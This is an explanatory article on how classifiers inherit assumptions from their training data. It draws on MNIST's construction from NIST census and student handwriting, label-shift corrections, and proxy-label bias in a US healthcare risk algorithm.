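# Training data bias: how classifiers reproduce the assumptions of their datasets

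## What a classifier takes from its training data

Training data bias is the tendency of a machine learning system to reproduce features of its data that result from how people gathered, filtered and labelled the data, and that have little to do with what the system should recognise. These systems are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as an image, a sentence or a patient's record, and return one answer from a fixed list. Developers of a modern classifier collect examples with the right answers, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The rule can therefore depend on patterns that hold only in the examples.

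A classifier that reads handwritten digits is a convenient example because almost anyone can check its work. MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digit images, usually split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. Its makers assembled it in the 1990s from the handwriting of American census staff and high school students, and researchers have used it to compare methods ever since. The task is now easy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%.

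### Training and testing

Each example in MNIST consists of an input $x$, here 784 pixel values, and a label $y$, the answer on record for that image. The training set is the collection of labelled examples from which the model learns. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, set out the standard procedure. A loss function puts a cost on each combination of predicted and recorded answer. In the simplest version the cost is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. For a rule $f$ and a training set $S$ of $n$ examples, the average loss is

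$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training then means choosing, from some family of rules (all the possible settings of a particular neural network, say), the one with the lowest $R_S$. This is average-loss training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so reproducing a clerk's mistake lowers the average loss as much as reading a digit correctly. It also weights all examples equally. If a style of handwriting makes up one example in a thousand, failing on it every time adds only a thousandth to the average 0-or-1 loss.

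A classifier could have a low average error on its training set because it memorised the examples, so developers measure its errors on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first such split to Woody Bledsoe. Around 1960, he trained a classifier on characters written by 40 people and tested it on characters from ten others, with an error of about 60%.

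A test score estimates the error on fresh cases from the same source, and it can do so very precisely. If a model misreads 50 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, its error rate is 0.5%, and chance in the draw of the test set accounts for an uncertainty of only about 0.14 percentage points either way, provided nobody picked the model by looking at that score. But the precision belongs to the one source. Write $P$ for the source of the dataset and $Q$ for the cases the model will meet in use. The error in use then splits into

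$$R_Q[f] = R_S[f] + \big(R_P[f] - R_S[f]\big) + \big(R_Q[f] - R_P[f]\big).$$

The difference $R_P - R_S$ is the generalisation gap, which a test set is meant to measure. The difference $R_Q - R_P$ is the change in risk when the classifier moves from the dataset's source to the place of use. More examples from $P$, however many, cannot reveal its size, because a test set drawn from the same collection has the same peculiarities as the training set. If every seven in the collection has a crossbar, a rule based only on crossbars will also find all the sevens in the test set.

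Even small changes in the source of the data can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Hardt and Recht describe attempts to rebuild the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Every model was substantially less accurate on the new images, although models that did better on the old test set also tended to do better on the new one. They conclude that generalisation in the textbook sense concerns more data from the same source and gives no assurance about data from any other.

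### What "bias" refers to

The literature uses the word "bias" for several things that can occur separately.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the cases on which the model will be used. TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings from the late 1980s, has 630 speakers, of whom 70% are men and 578 are white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. It might have been close to ideal for a speech recogniser meant for the company's staff, but not for one meant for the American public. Hardt and Recht are not surprised that early recognisers performed unevenly across demographic groups.

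"Bias" can also mean an unfair outcome for people, which can occur even when the data has no faults. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who knows exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires those above a threshold. This rule disadvantages anyone likely to take the parental leave the company offers. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal tests of fairness, most of them variations on equal acceptance rates across groups, equal error rates, or scores that mean the same thing for every group. Any two of these three kinds of equality conflict except in special cases, so someone has to decide which one suits each use.

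A model can be accurate for a group and still treat it unfairly. The Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, is used to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A standard model is right about 85% of the time overall and nearly 93% of the time for women. Almost all the women in the data fall below the cutoff, so a model could score well on them by always predicting "below", but it would be wrong about every woman who earns more.

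Inductive bias, finally, is a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others, and no learner can do without it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the short calculation behind this. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ labels, so that $k^n$ different labellings exist, and suppose a learner begins by treating all of them as equally likely. It then sees the right labels for $m$ inputs. That leaves $k^{n-m}$ labellings consistent with the evidence. Now take an input it has not seen. Exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the surviving labellings call it a seven, so the probability of a seven is

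$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

If a learner treats every possible labelling of handwritten digits as equally likely before training, its expected accuracy on images outside the training data stays at 10%, however many examples it has seen. To do better, it must favour some labellings in advance, such as those that give the same label to images differing in only a few pixels.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Two papers dispute the conclusion, which some readers draw from them, that no learning method is better justified than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that a procedure working from data alone must have an inductive bias, but argues that many standard algorithms also take a model as an input, which the user chooses and can justify for the problem at hand. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*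 (2023) argues on more empirical grounds that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, which the preferences of neural networks happen to fit. Both replies seem right, but neither shows that a preference that suits most problems will pick the intended rule when a dataset allows several.

### A fixed list of answers

A digit reader has ten labels and no way to decline. In the usual design the network computes a score $z_i$ for each digit and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

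$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's ten outputs, one for each digit, are positive and add up to one for any input. If the input is a letter K or a coffee stain, the network still divides all the probability among the digits, and the digit with the largest share, which is always at least 10%, becomes the answer.

A digit classifier shown a letter can give one digit a high probability instead of giving all ten about 10% each, so its top probability is not a reliable warning that the image isn't a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a network that misclassified 1.69% of MNIST's test digits. Its top probability averaged 92% on letters in printed typefaces, 86% on handwritten characters that were not digits, and 91% on one kind of random noise. On the test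 digits it misclassified, the average was 86%, lower than on printed letters. The top probability was still somewhat useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen test digit scored higher than a randomly chosen printed letter 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A more accurate network does not remove the difficulty. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes a network with a test error of 0.51%. Its top probability averaged 99.1% on digits and 82.1% on handwritten letters, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters. Some of this confidence is reasonable, since a handwritten O on its own looks just like a zero. But the paper also proves that the architecture itself produces high confidence far from the training data. The common type of network it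 covers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. An input moved far enough in almost any direction eventually stays in one region, where one score grows faster than the rest and its probability approaches one. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. When Hein and colleagues trained a network to spread its probability evenly on noise, its average confidence fell to about 10% on noise but only to 75% on letters.

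Adding an eleventh label, "other", to a digit classifier helps only with the kinds of input the developer thought to include under it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that nobody can train on examples of every unknown thing. Separate detectors for foreign inputs have a related weakness when they rely on the classifier's internal features or confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such detectors check whether the features are unusual or the confidence is low, rather than whether the input belongs with the training data. A letter whose strokes produce the features of a seven will therefore pass as a digit.

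### How class frequencies carry over

The mix of labels in the training set is also an assumption, and its effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model is trained to tell ones from sevens using 1,000 examples of each, and 60 of the sevens and 40 of the ones contain the same ambiguous mark, a short flag on a slanted stem. The average cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, is lowest when the model gives such a mark a 60% chance of being a seven, because 60% of the training examples that look like it are sevens.

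If the model is then used where only one such digit in ten is a seven, 1,000 new digits will include 100 sevens and 900 ones. If people write each digit as before, the mark appears in 6 of the sevens and 36 of the ones, so the correct probability of a seven is 6 out of 42, or about 14%. The model still gives 60%, so it labels every mark a seven and is wrong on 36 of the 42. It learned the shapes correctly, but its 60% depends on the even mix of sevens and ones in its training set.

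Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. Let $p_t(i)$ be the share of label $i$ in training, $p(i)$ its share in use, and $p_t(i \mid x)$ the model's original output. Then

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{p(i)}{p_t(i)}\, p_t(i \mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{p(j)}{p_t(j)}\, p_t(j \mid x)}.$$

For the ambiguous mark, the seven gets $(0.1/0.5) \times 0.6 = 0.12$ and the one gets $(0.9/0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.72$. Dividing 0.12 by their sum, 0.84, again gives 14%. The formula comes from applying Bayes' theorem once with the old frequencies and once with the new, assuming that the appearance of inputs within each label stays the same.

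Classes often appear in different proportions in the training data than where the classifier is used. Medical researchers often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, though the sick are a small minority outside the study. Lipton, Wang and Smola note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that developers usually train vision systems on balanced classes too. Better training on the same data doesn't solve the problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes a case with a 50/50 class split in training and a 20/80 split in use, where even the best possible rule for the training population needs correcting. In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues, a network trained on equal classes was right 90.1% of the time when one class had shrunk to 10%. Using the true class frequencies to correct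 its outputs raised accuracy to 94.0%. When the true frequencies are unknown, one can estimate them from the model's outputs on new unlabelled cases, correct the outputs, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the simulation, this method overestimated the rare class's share at 14.7%, but accuracy still reached 93.6%.

The correction depends mainly on label shift, meaning that the label frequencies have changed but the inputs for each label look as they did before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, considers this assumption reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms or a writer's choice of digit causes the mark. If instead the mix of inputs has changed but the probability of each label given an input has not, the original 60% was right and the correction makes it wrong. Every label must also have appeared in training, because the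 formula divides by its share of the training data. If a digit reader is shown a letter, it has no probability for that letter to reweight. Finally, the model's probabilities must be roughly accurate before the correction. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, observe that most classifiers, including deep networks, don't produce accurate probabilities and are often overconfident until recalibrated. If the 60% should have been 50%, for example, the right figure after correction is 10%.

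### Where assumptions enter

Class frequencies are unusually easy to handle because one known ratio per label describes the whole difference. Most assumptions in a dataset have no such formula. They enter the dataset at three points.

One thing a classifier takes from its training data is the label's definition of the outcome. A lender may want to predict default, but in a dataset that Hardt and Recht cite, the recorded outcome covers payments 90 days late on any account, new collection accounts and certain public records. More data makes the model better at predicting that recorded outcome, but does not bring the outcome any closer to what the lender wants to predict.

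The choice of examples and their proportions also affect what a classifier learns. MNIST contains only digits, all written by Americans, so a model trained on it has no evidence about how anyone else writes a seven.

A classifier also learns which cues happen to accompany a label. Suppose a clerk scanned all the sevens on a machine that leaves a faint grey line down the margin. A rule that looks for the line would have as low an average loss as one that reads the stroke, and it would do just as well on a test set scanned the same way. Once someone replaces the scanner, the line disappears and the rule no longer recognizes sevens. Adjusting for class frequencies won't correct this.

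## How MNIST was made and what it assumes

The digits in MNIST come from a US government effort to find out whether machines could read handwritten census forms. Staff at the Census Bureau had heard for almost thirty years that such machines were close, and in the late 1980s they asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help check the claims. The two agencies sent a collection of handwritten characters to companies and universities, scored their programs on a second collection, and met the entrants in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in May 1992. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) describes how NIST gathered both collections and why most entrants found the second one harder.

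The organisers gave entrants characters that NIST had already cut out of the forms, one to an image. Reading a real form also means finding the fields, separating the characters and using context to correct mistakes. The organisers chose the narrower task because people in the field had long measured progress by it. They warned readers not to assume that good results on it would carry over to unconstrained handwriting. MNIST inherited this restriction to isolated characters.

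### Two groups of writers

The training digits came from 2,100 of 3,400 permanent Census Bureau field workers, who filled in and returned a form with boxes for digits and letters. The test digits came from 500 high school mathematics and science students, who filled in a similar form as a short exercise in class. Wilkinson and colleagues judged the workers who replied to be clearly more motivated than the 1,300 who did not, and possibly more motivated than the students, who had no choice. They also thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. If so, the people who wrote the training digits were more careful than the people whose writing the Bureau wanted to read.

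According to Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, the NIST form asked every writer for 130 digits, 13 of each. Digits in everyday numbers are less evenly distributed. To generate realistic amounts for bank cheques, Wagstaff uses the Newcomb-Benford law, under which the first digit is $n$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/n)$, so a leading 1 is about 30% likely and a leading 9 less than 5%. Because the NIST digits appear in nearly equal numbers, a classifier trained on them would need a correction before reading the first digits of cheques.

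NIST then ran a program to cut the characters out of the scanned forms, using an older version for the Census workers' forms than for the students'. Five hundred forms have room for 65,000 digits. NIST got 53,449 usable digits (82%) from the first 500 Census forms and 58,646 (90%) from the 500 student forms. The older program failed mostly on characters that touched or overlapped. If people who run their digits together also write them less clearly, the program removed many of the hardest digits from the Census collection.

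The two collections have confusing names. NIST issued the Census workers' characters as Special Database 3 (SD3) and the students' as Test Data 1 (TD1). Both are now part of Special Database 19, the full collection of forms from 3,600 writers, which NIST still distributes. The student part is named hsf_4 there. The MNIST web page and later papers call the student digits SD-1, but Yadav and Bottou (2019) point out in *Cold Case* that this is a mistake, because Special Database 1 is an earlier release from 1990. "Census set" and "student set" are clearer names.

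### Training on one group and testing on the other

Twenty-six organisations returned results to NIST, and about half of their systems misread fewer than 5% of the student digits. A person classifying about two digits a second misread 1.57% of the first 10,000. Most entrants said the student characters looked different from the Census characters and were harder to read. One entrant suggested a way to check this, and NIST carried it out after the conference.

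NIST took 500 writers from each set (slightly fewer for Census letters) and divided them into ten blocks. To test a classifier on the same set it was trained on, NIST trained it on nine blocks and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this ten times. To test it on the other set, NIST trained it on nine blocks of the first set and tested it on all ten blocks of the second. No writer appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier reduced each image to a short list of numbers (48 for a digit), compared it with every training example, and chose the label whose examples were closest overall. The table gives the average error rate, with the standard deviation across blocks after the ± sign. The original tables are headed "Correct %", but the entries are error rates.

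| Characters | Training set | Error on Census characters | Error on student characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Census | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| Digits | Student | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |
| Capital letters | Census | 14.2% ± 1.4 | 19.4% ± 1.4 |
| Capital letters | Student | 19.3% ± 1.7 | 16.5% ± 1.4 |
| Lower-case letters | Census | 19.6% ± 1.4 | 23.5% ± 1.4 |
| Lower-case letters | Student | 25.9% ± 1.8 | 19.2% ± 1.1 |

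A developer who had only the Census digits would have measured an error of 1.7%. On the students' digits the same classifier made four times as many mistakes. With the Census set as the source $P$ and the students as the place of use $Q$, the change in risk is

$$R_Q[f] - R_P[f] = 6.8 - 1.7 = 5.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The other row for digits shows how much of this difference arises because student digits are harder to read. Even a classifier trained on student digits misread 3.8% of them, 2.1 points more than the Census classifier's error on Census digits. The remaining 3.0 points, from 3.8% to 6.8%, come from training on Census digits instead of student digits.

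Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the student set was the more general of the two. A classifier trained on it had about the same error on both groups, and they took this to mean that the student set already contained the kinds of digit found in the Census set. The results on Census digits make that doubtful. On the same Census images, the student-trained classifier made twice as many errors as the Census-trained one (3.5% against 1.7%). The gap was similar on student digits, where the Census-trained classifier made 1.8 times as many errors as the student-trained one. The student digits were more varied, and training on them gave a lower worst-case error, but they were not a substitute for the Census examples.

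It is also uncertain whether the writers caused the difference. The same two groups wrote the letters, but the two cross-errors were practically equal for capitals, and the Census set was no easier than the student set for lower-case letters. If Census workers were neater, their letters should have been easier too. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore considered this explanation unproven and noted that the older cutting program might have produced the gap by discarding difficult digits. They proposed cutting up the Census forms again with the newer program and repeating the comparison. The original MNIST web page, reproduced in Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* (2014), later attributed the cleaner Census digits to the two groups of writers and did not mention the cutting program.

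### Crossed sevens

One obvious difference between the sets was the crossed seven, which many Europeans write with a short bar through the stem. It was far more common among the students than among the Census workers. Kodak entered two digit-recognition systems that differed only in their training data. The first learned from the Census set, and the second from the Census set with crossed sevens added. The addition cut the error rate on student digits from 4.7% to 4.1%, or nearly 400 fewer misread digits on a test of this size.

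AEG, a German entrant, also trained on the Census set for the conference. When it repeated the test using its own database for training, its error fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. Kodak's result comes close to a controlled experiment on a single missing style, since Kodak changed only one thing. AEG's is weaker evidence about any particular gap in the Census set because it replaced all the training data at once.

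A few crossed sevens in the training data might not have been enough. A pattern that occurs rarely in training has little effect on a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as one would expect when training minimizes average loss. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this as a weakness of neural networks and give crossed sevens as an example. Methods that store every training example and look for the nearest ones can do better with a rare style, since even one stored crossed seven may be close to a new one. NIST's cross-test used a classifier of this kind, which still lost three points on student digits when it was trained on the wrong set.

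Kodak could make its repair because somebody knew which style was missing. At the meeting, participants asked NIST to tell them in future what part of the country or the world the test writers came from, so that systems could learn "Handwriting Dialects". They also asked for two separate tests, one using digits from the same source as the training data and the other using digits from elsewhere, because real applications involve both. Other requests were to divide the student set into training and test parts, and to test whether systems could reject images that were not characters. Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories, a member of the organising committee, compiled these requests with Thomas Vogl.

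### Mixing the two sources

Burges went on to make MNIST with Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes. They had it ready by the summer of 1994 and released it in 1998. They explained on its web page that NIST had intended one set for training and the other for testing, but that an experiment's conclusions should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore put samples from both kinds of writer into both MNIST's training set and its test set.

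MNIST's creators began with the student digits, which NIST had supplied in scrambled order, and sorted them by writer using the writers' identity numbers. The digits of the first 250 students went into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, nearly 30,000 in each. They then filled the training set up to 60,000 with digits from the beginning of the Census set, and the test set up to 60,000 with Census digits from number 35,000 onwards. No person's writing appears in both. They published the whole training set but only 10,000 of the test digits, about half from each source.

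This solved the problem the 1992 entrants had complained about. MNIST's training set contains student handwriting, including crossed sevens, so models train on it before they are tested on it. Because no writer appears in both the training and test sets, a model can't score better by memorizing how a particular person writes a four. The new arrangement was clearly better than the old one for comparing learning methods, which was its purpose.

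Mixing the sources also removed the test on a different population. LeCun, Cortes and Burges had in effect divided the student set, as requested, but MNIST has no second test set from another source. Because $P$ and $Q$ are now the same mixture, the change in risk between them is zero by construction, and an MNIST score does not measure the kind of loss that the conference had measured at 5.1 points.

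A single score on a mixed test can conceal a difference between the groups as well. If half the test digits come from each source, the overall error is

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_{\text{Census}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_{\text{student}}.$$

On such an even mixture of Census and student digits, the Census-trained classifier in NIST's table would have an error of about 4.3% and the student-trained one about 3.7%. These similar totals hide that the Census-trained classifier makes half as many errors as the other on Census digits and nearly twice as many on student digits. Someone choosing a classifier for the public would want to see the error for each group separately. MNIST's makers also chose the even split themselves, and it does not match any population of people who fill in forms.

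MNIST kept several assumptions of the NIST collections. All the writers were in the United States. The Census workers were in many parts of the country, and Wagstaff reports that the students were in Maryland. They all wrote in boxes on a sample form. Every image holds exactly one digit, separated from its neighbours.

The last restriction removes information that people have when they read real numbers. Wagstaff gives the example of a five-digit number whose last digit could be a five or a nine. The first four digits don't help if a different person wrote each one, but if one person wrote all five and the middle digit is a clear nine, the reader can compare it with the last. In Wagstaff's example, the comparison suggests that the last digit is not a nine, and its label is five. MNIST did not include the writers' identities, so for many years nobody could use its digits to assemble numbers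 that were each written by one person.

LeCun, Cortes and Burges added a further assumption by preparing all the images in the same way. NIST's originals are black and white, 128 pixels on each side. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which produced grey pixels along the edges. They then placed it in a field of 28 by 28 pixels, with its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, at the centre. Any program that uses a model trained on MNIST has to prepare new images in the same way. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* notes that some classification methods do better when the images are centred on the smallest rectangle around the digit instead of on its centre of mass.

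### What the 2019 reconstruction found

By the late 2010s nobody had the exact program that turned the NIST images into MNIST. The published description omits details such as how the makers cropped each digit, handled stray specks of ink, and rounded positions to whole pixels. The makers had also lost the 50,000 test digits they never released. Yadav and Bottou set out to recover the program and the missing digits by working backwards from the images.

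They wrote a first version of the program from the description and a surviving piece of old image-scaling code. Its output looked like MNIST, but they could not reliably pair its images with the real ones because many digits have nearly the same shape. They found a few certain matches by looking at extremes. The faintest zero in their set, for example, had to be the faintest zero in MNIST. They adjusted the program until it reproduced the grey edge pixels of those digits. Then they used an algorithm to find the best pairing of all 60,000 training images, examined the worst pairs, and adjusted the program again. In the final version, 59,853 of the training images line up exactly with their originals and the other 147 are off by one pixel. For most images, no pixel differs by more than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

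After matching every image to its source, Yadav and Bottou could identify its writer. The first 5,001 images of the public test set appear to be a random selection of digits written by the 250 test students. The other 4,999 are consecutive images from the Census set, written by only 48 people. Census writers therefore contributed about 104 test digits each on average, compared with about 20 for students. The training set has more writers, 539 by Wagstaff's count. The MNIST web page mentions approximately 250, which is the number of students alone.

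Having few writers makes a test score less certain than it looks. The usual margin of error assumes that each digit is an independent draw. Digits by one person are not independent, because someone who writes one odd four will probably write more. If each writer supplies $m$ digits and the errors on two digits by the same writer have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor of

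$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 104$ and a correlation of only 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the factor is about 2, so the 4,999 Census digits would be equivalent to roughly 2,500 independent ones.

Yadav and Bottou play down the worry because the Census digits are clean enough to add little to the total error. If so, most of the errors on MNIST fall on the student digits, and a model's error rate on those must be close to double its published error rate. A model with a published error rate of 0.5% could be misreading almost 1% of the students' digits.

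The order of the training images also reflects their origin. For most of the file, student digits in random order alternate with Census digits in their original order, which groups them by writer. Training procedures usually adjust a network after each small batch of examples. If a developer takes the batches straight from the file, one person probably wrote about half the digits in each. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images first.

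Yadav and Bottou also found a mistake in the centring. The makers of MNIST meant to place each digit's centre of mass at the centre of the field, but a rounding error left it half a pixel away on average. Yadav and Bottou report that a model trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test, although they do not give a figure. A model trained on the standard images avoids this loss because those images have the same displacement as the test images.

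Other traces are fainter. The scaling code left a weak repeating pattern in the dark parts of thick strokes, which Yadav and Bottou traced to a factor of 0.99 in the old program. MNIST also has more pixels with the value 128 than their version, and they could not think of a simple procedure that would explain the excess. No one knows whether any classifier uses these marks.

Yadav and Bottou also recovered close copies of the 50,000 unreleased test digits, which let them study how much repeated use had made the public test set less reliable.

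### Digits drawn on a tablet

Testing a trained network on digits from outside MNIST is the simplest way to see the effect of how MNIST's images were prepared. Mehlig (2019) proposes this as an exercise in the lecture notes *Artifical Neural Networks*. Students first train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small features everywhere in an image. The best one in the notes classifies about 99% of MNIST's held-out digits correctly. Students then draw their own digits on an iPad, save them as image files, and run the network on them.

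The network does very poorly on the raw drawings, although a person can read them at a glance. Scaling and centring the drawings as in MNIST raises accuracy to about 90%. That is still about ten errors per hundred drawings, compared with the one or so expected from its accuracy on MNIST.

Mehlig then compares the images by eye and sees that the tablet digits have much thinner strokes. The MNIST recipe fixes a digit's size and position but not its line thickness, which depends on the pen, the scanner and how large the person wrote. Mehlig applies a published method for normalising line thickness, measures about 9.7 for MNIST on that method's scale, and adjusts the tablet digits to 10. The network now misreads 2 of 60, an accuracy of about 97%.

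Sixty digits are too few to measure exactly how much the thickness affects accuracy. With 2 errors in 60, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 11%, and 90% accuracy would mean only 6 errors. Mehlig calls the comparison rough and asks whether the tablet digits still differ from MNIST in other ways. The evidence that scaling and centring helped is stronger, because the network failed on the raw drawings but classified most of them correctly after this step.

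Mehlig also mentions the remedy of adding tablet digits to the training set, as Kodak had done with crossed sevens. Normalising the strokes requires no change to the network, but every later user has to repeat the step. With added examples, the network can learn to handle thin strokes itself, if someone collects and labels enough of them. Either way, the developer first has to discover that stroke thickness matters. Testing on digits held back from MNIST would not have revealed this, because they have the same thick strokes.

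## Choosing what to predict

MNIST's labels are close to what its users want to know. NIST asked people to write particular digits, so apart from occasional mistakes the label on an image is the digit its writer intended. Few classifiers are trained on labels this good. A hospital may want to know which patients will need the most care, but its database records bills, diagnoses and test results, not need. The developer has to choose a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for need.

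A model can predict a proxy label perfectly and still give wrong answers. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of medical care a year for patients in group A, but only $1,600 in group B, whose members have more trouble getting to a doctor. A model that predicts next year's costs without error would predict $8,000 for both a group A patient with four illnesses and a group B patient with five. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone above $8,500, group A patients qualify with five illnesses, but group B patients need six. As with the lender's records of late payments, more data of the same kind would not narrow this gap, and a test set labelled with costs would not reveal it.

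### Predicting cost in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to one widely used product, including its inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict.

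The study covered insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

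As a prediction of cost, the score treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. Writing $R$ for the score and $C$ for the cost, this means that

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}],$$

a property called calibration across groups. The same equation fails badly with illness in place of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results agreed: at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

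Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons from earlier research, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

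"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" uses a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. Among patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. It relied on illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, information no hospital could have in advance.

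A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on patients held out of training. The table shows what share of all later costs and illnesses each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and what percentage of those patients were Black.

| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
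|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for about a quarter less of the total costs and 40% more of the chronic conditions. These programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that avoidable costs or a measure of health would suit that purpose better. A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would still have a reason to predict total costs.

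A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the real gap in health was wider than the recorded gap.

Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

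The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new label was still experimental when the study appeared, but the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to build it into a later version.

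The case now appears in guidance for developers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers models of hospital readmission, cites it and includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Cost is still used as a target, however. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up prediction problems, uses expected cost in its care-management task but notes that cost is an imperfect proxy for need.

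### Predicting deaths that treatment prevented

A label can mislead even when it records exactly the outcome of interest. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that one method, which produced readable rules, linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death, although doctors consider asthma dangerous for such patients. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

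The hospital needed to know a patient's risk before deciding on treatment, but the data recorded deaths after treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates these two quantities. The average outcome under past practice for people with features $X$ is $E[Y \mid X]$, and the average outcome without the intervention is $E[Y(0) \mid X]$. If $T=1$ marks the people who received the intervention and $Y(1)$ is the outcome with it, then

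$$E[Y \mid X] = E[Y(0) \mid X] + P(T=1 \mid X)\; E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X, T=1].$$

Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5% with it, and that 95% of them receive it. The recorded death rate would then be $20 - 0.95 \times 15 = 5.75\%$. In the project's data, about 10.9% of all patients died, so asthma would look protective. But if a hospital relied on the 5.75% and sent asthmatic patients home, about 20% of them would die.

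The distortion grows with the share of similar people who received the intervention. In the care-management data of *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, only about 0.9% of records involve enrolment, so enrolment can have little effect on average costs. Asthmatic patients, by contrast, usually received intensive care.

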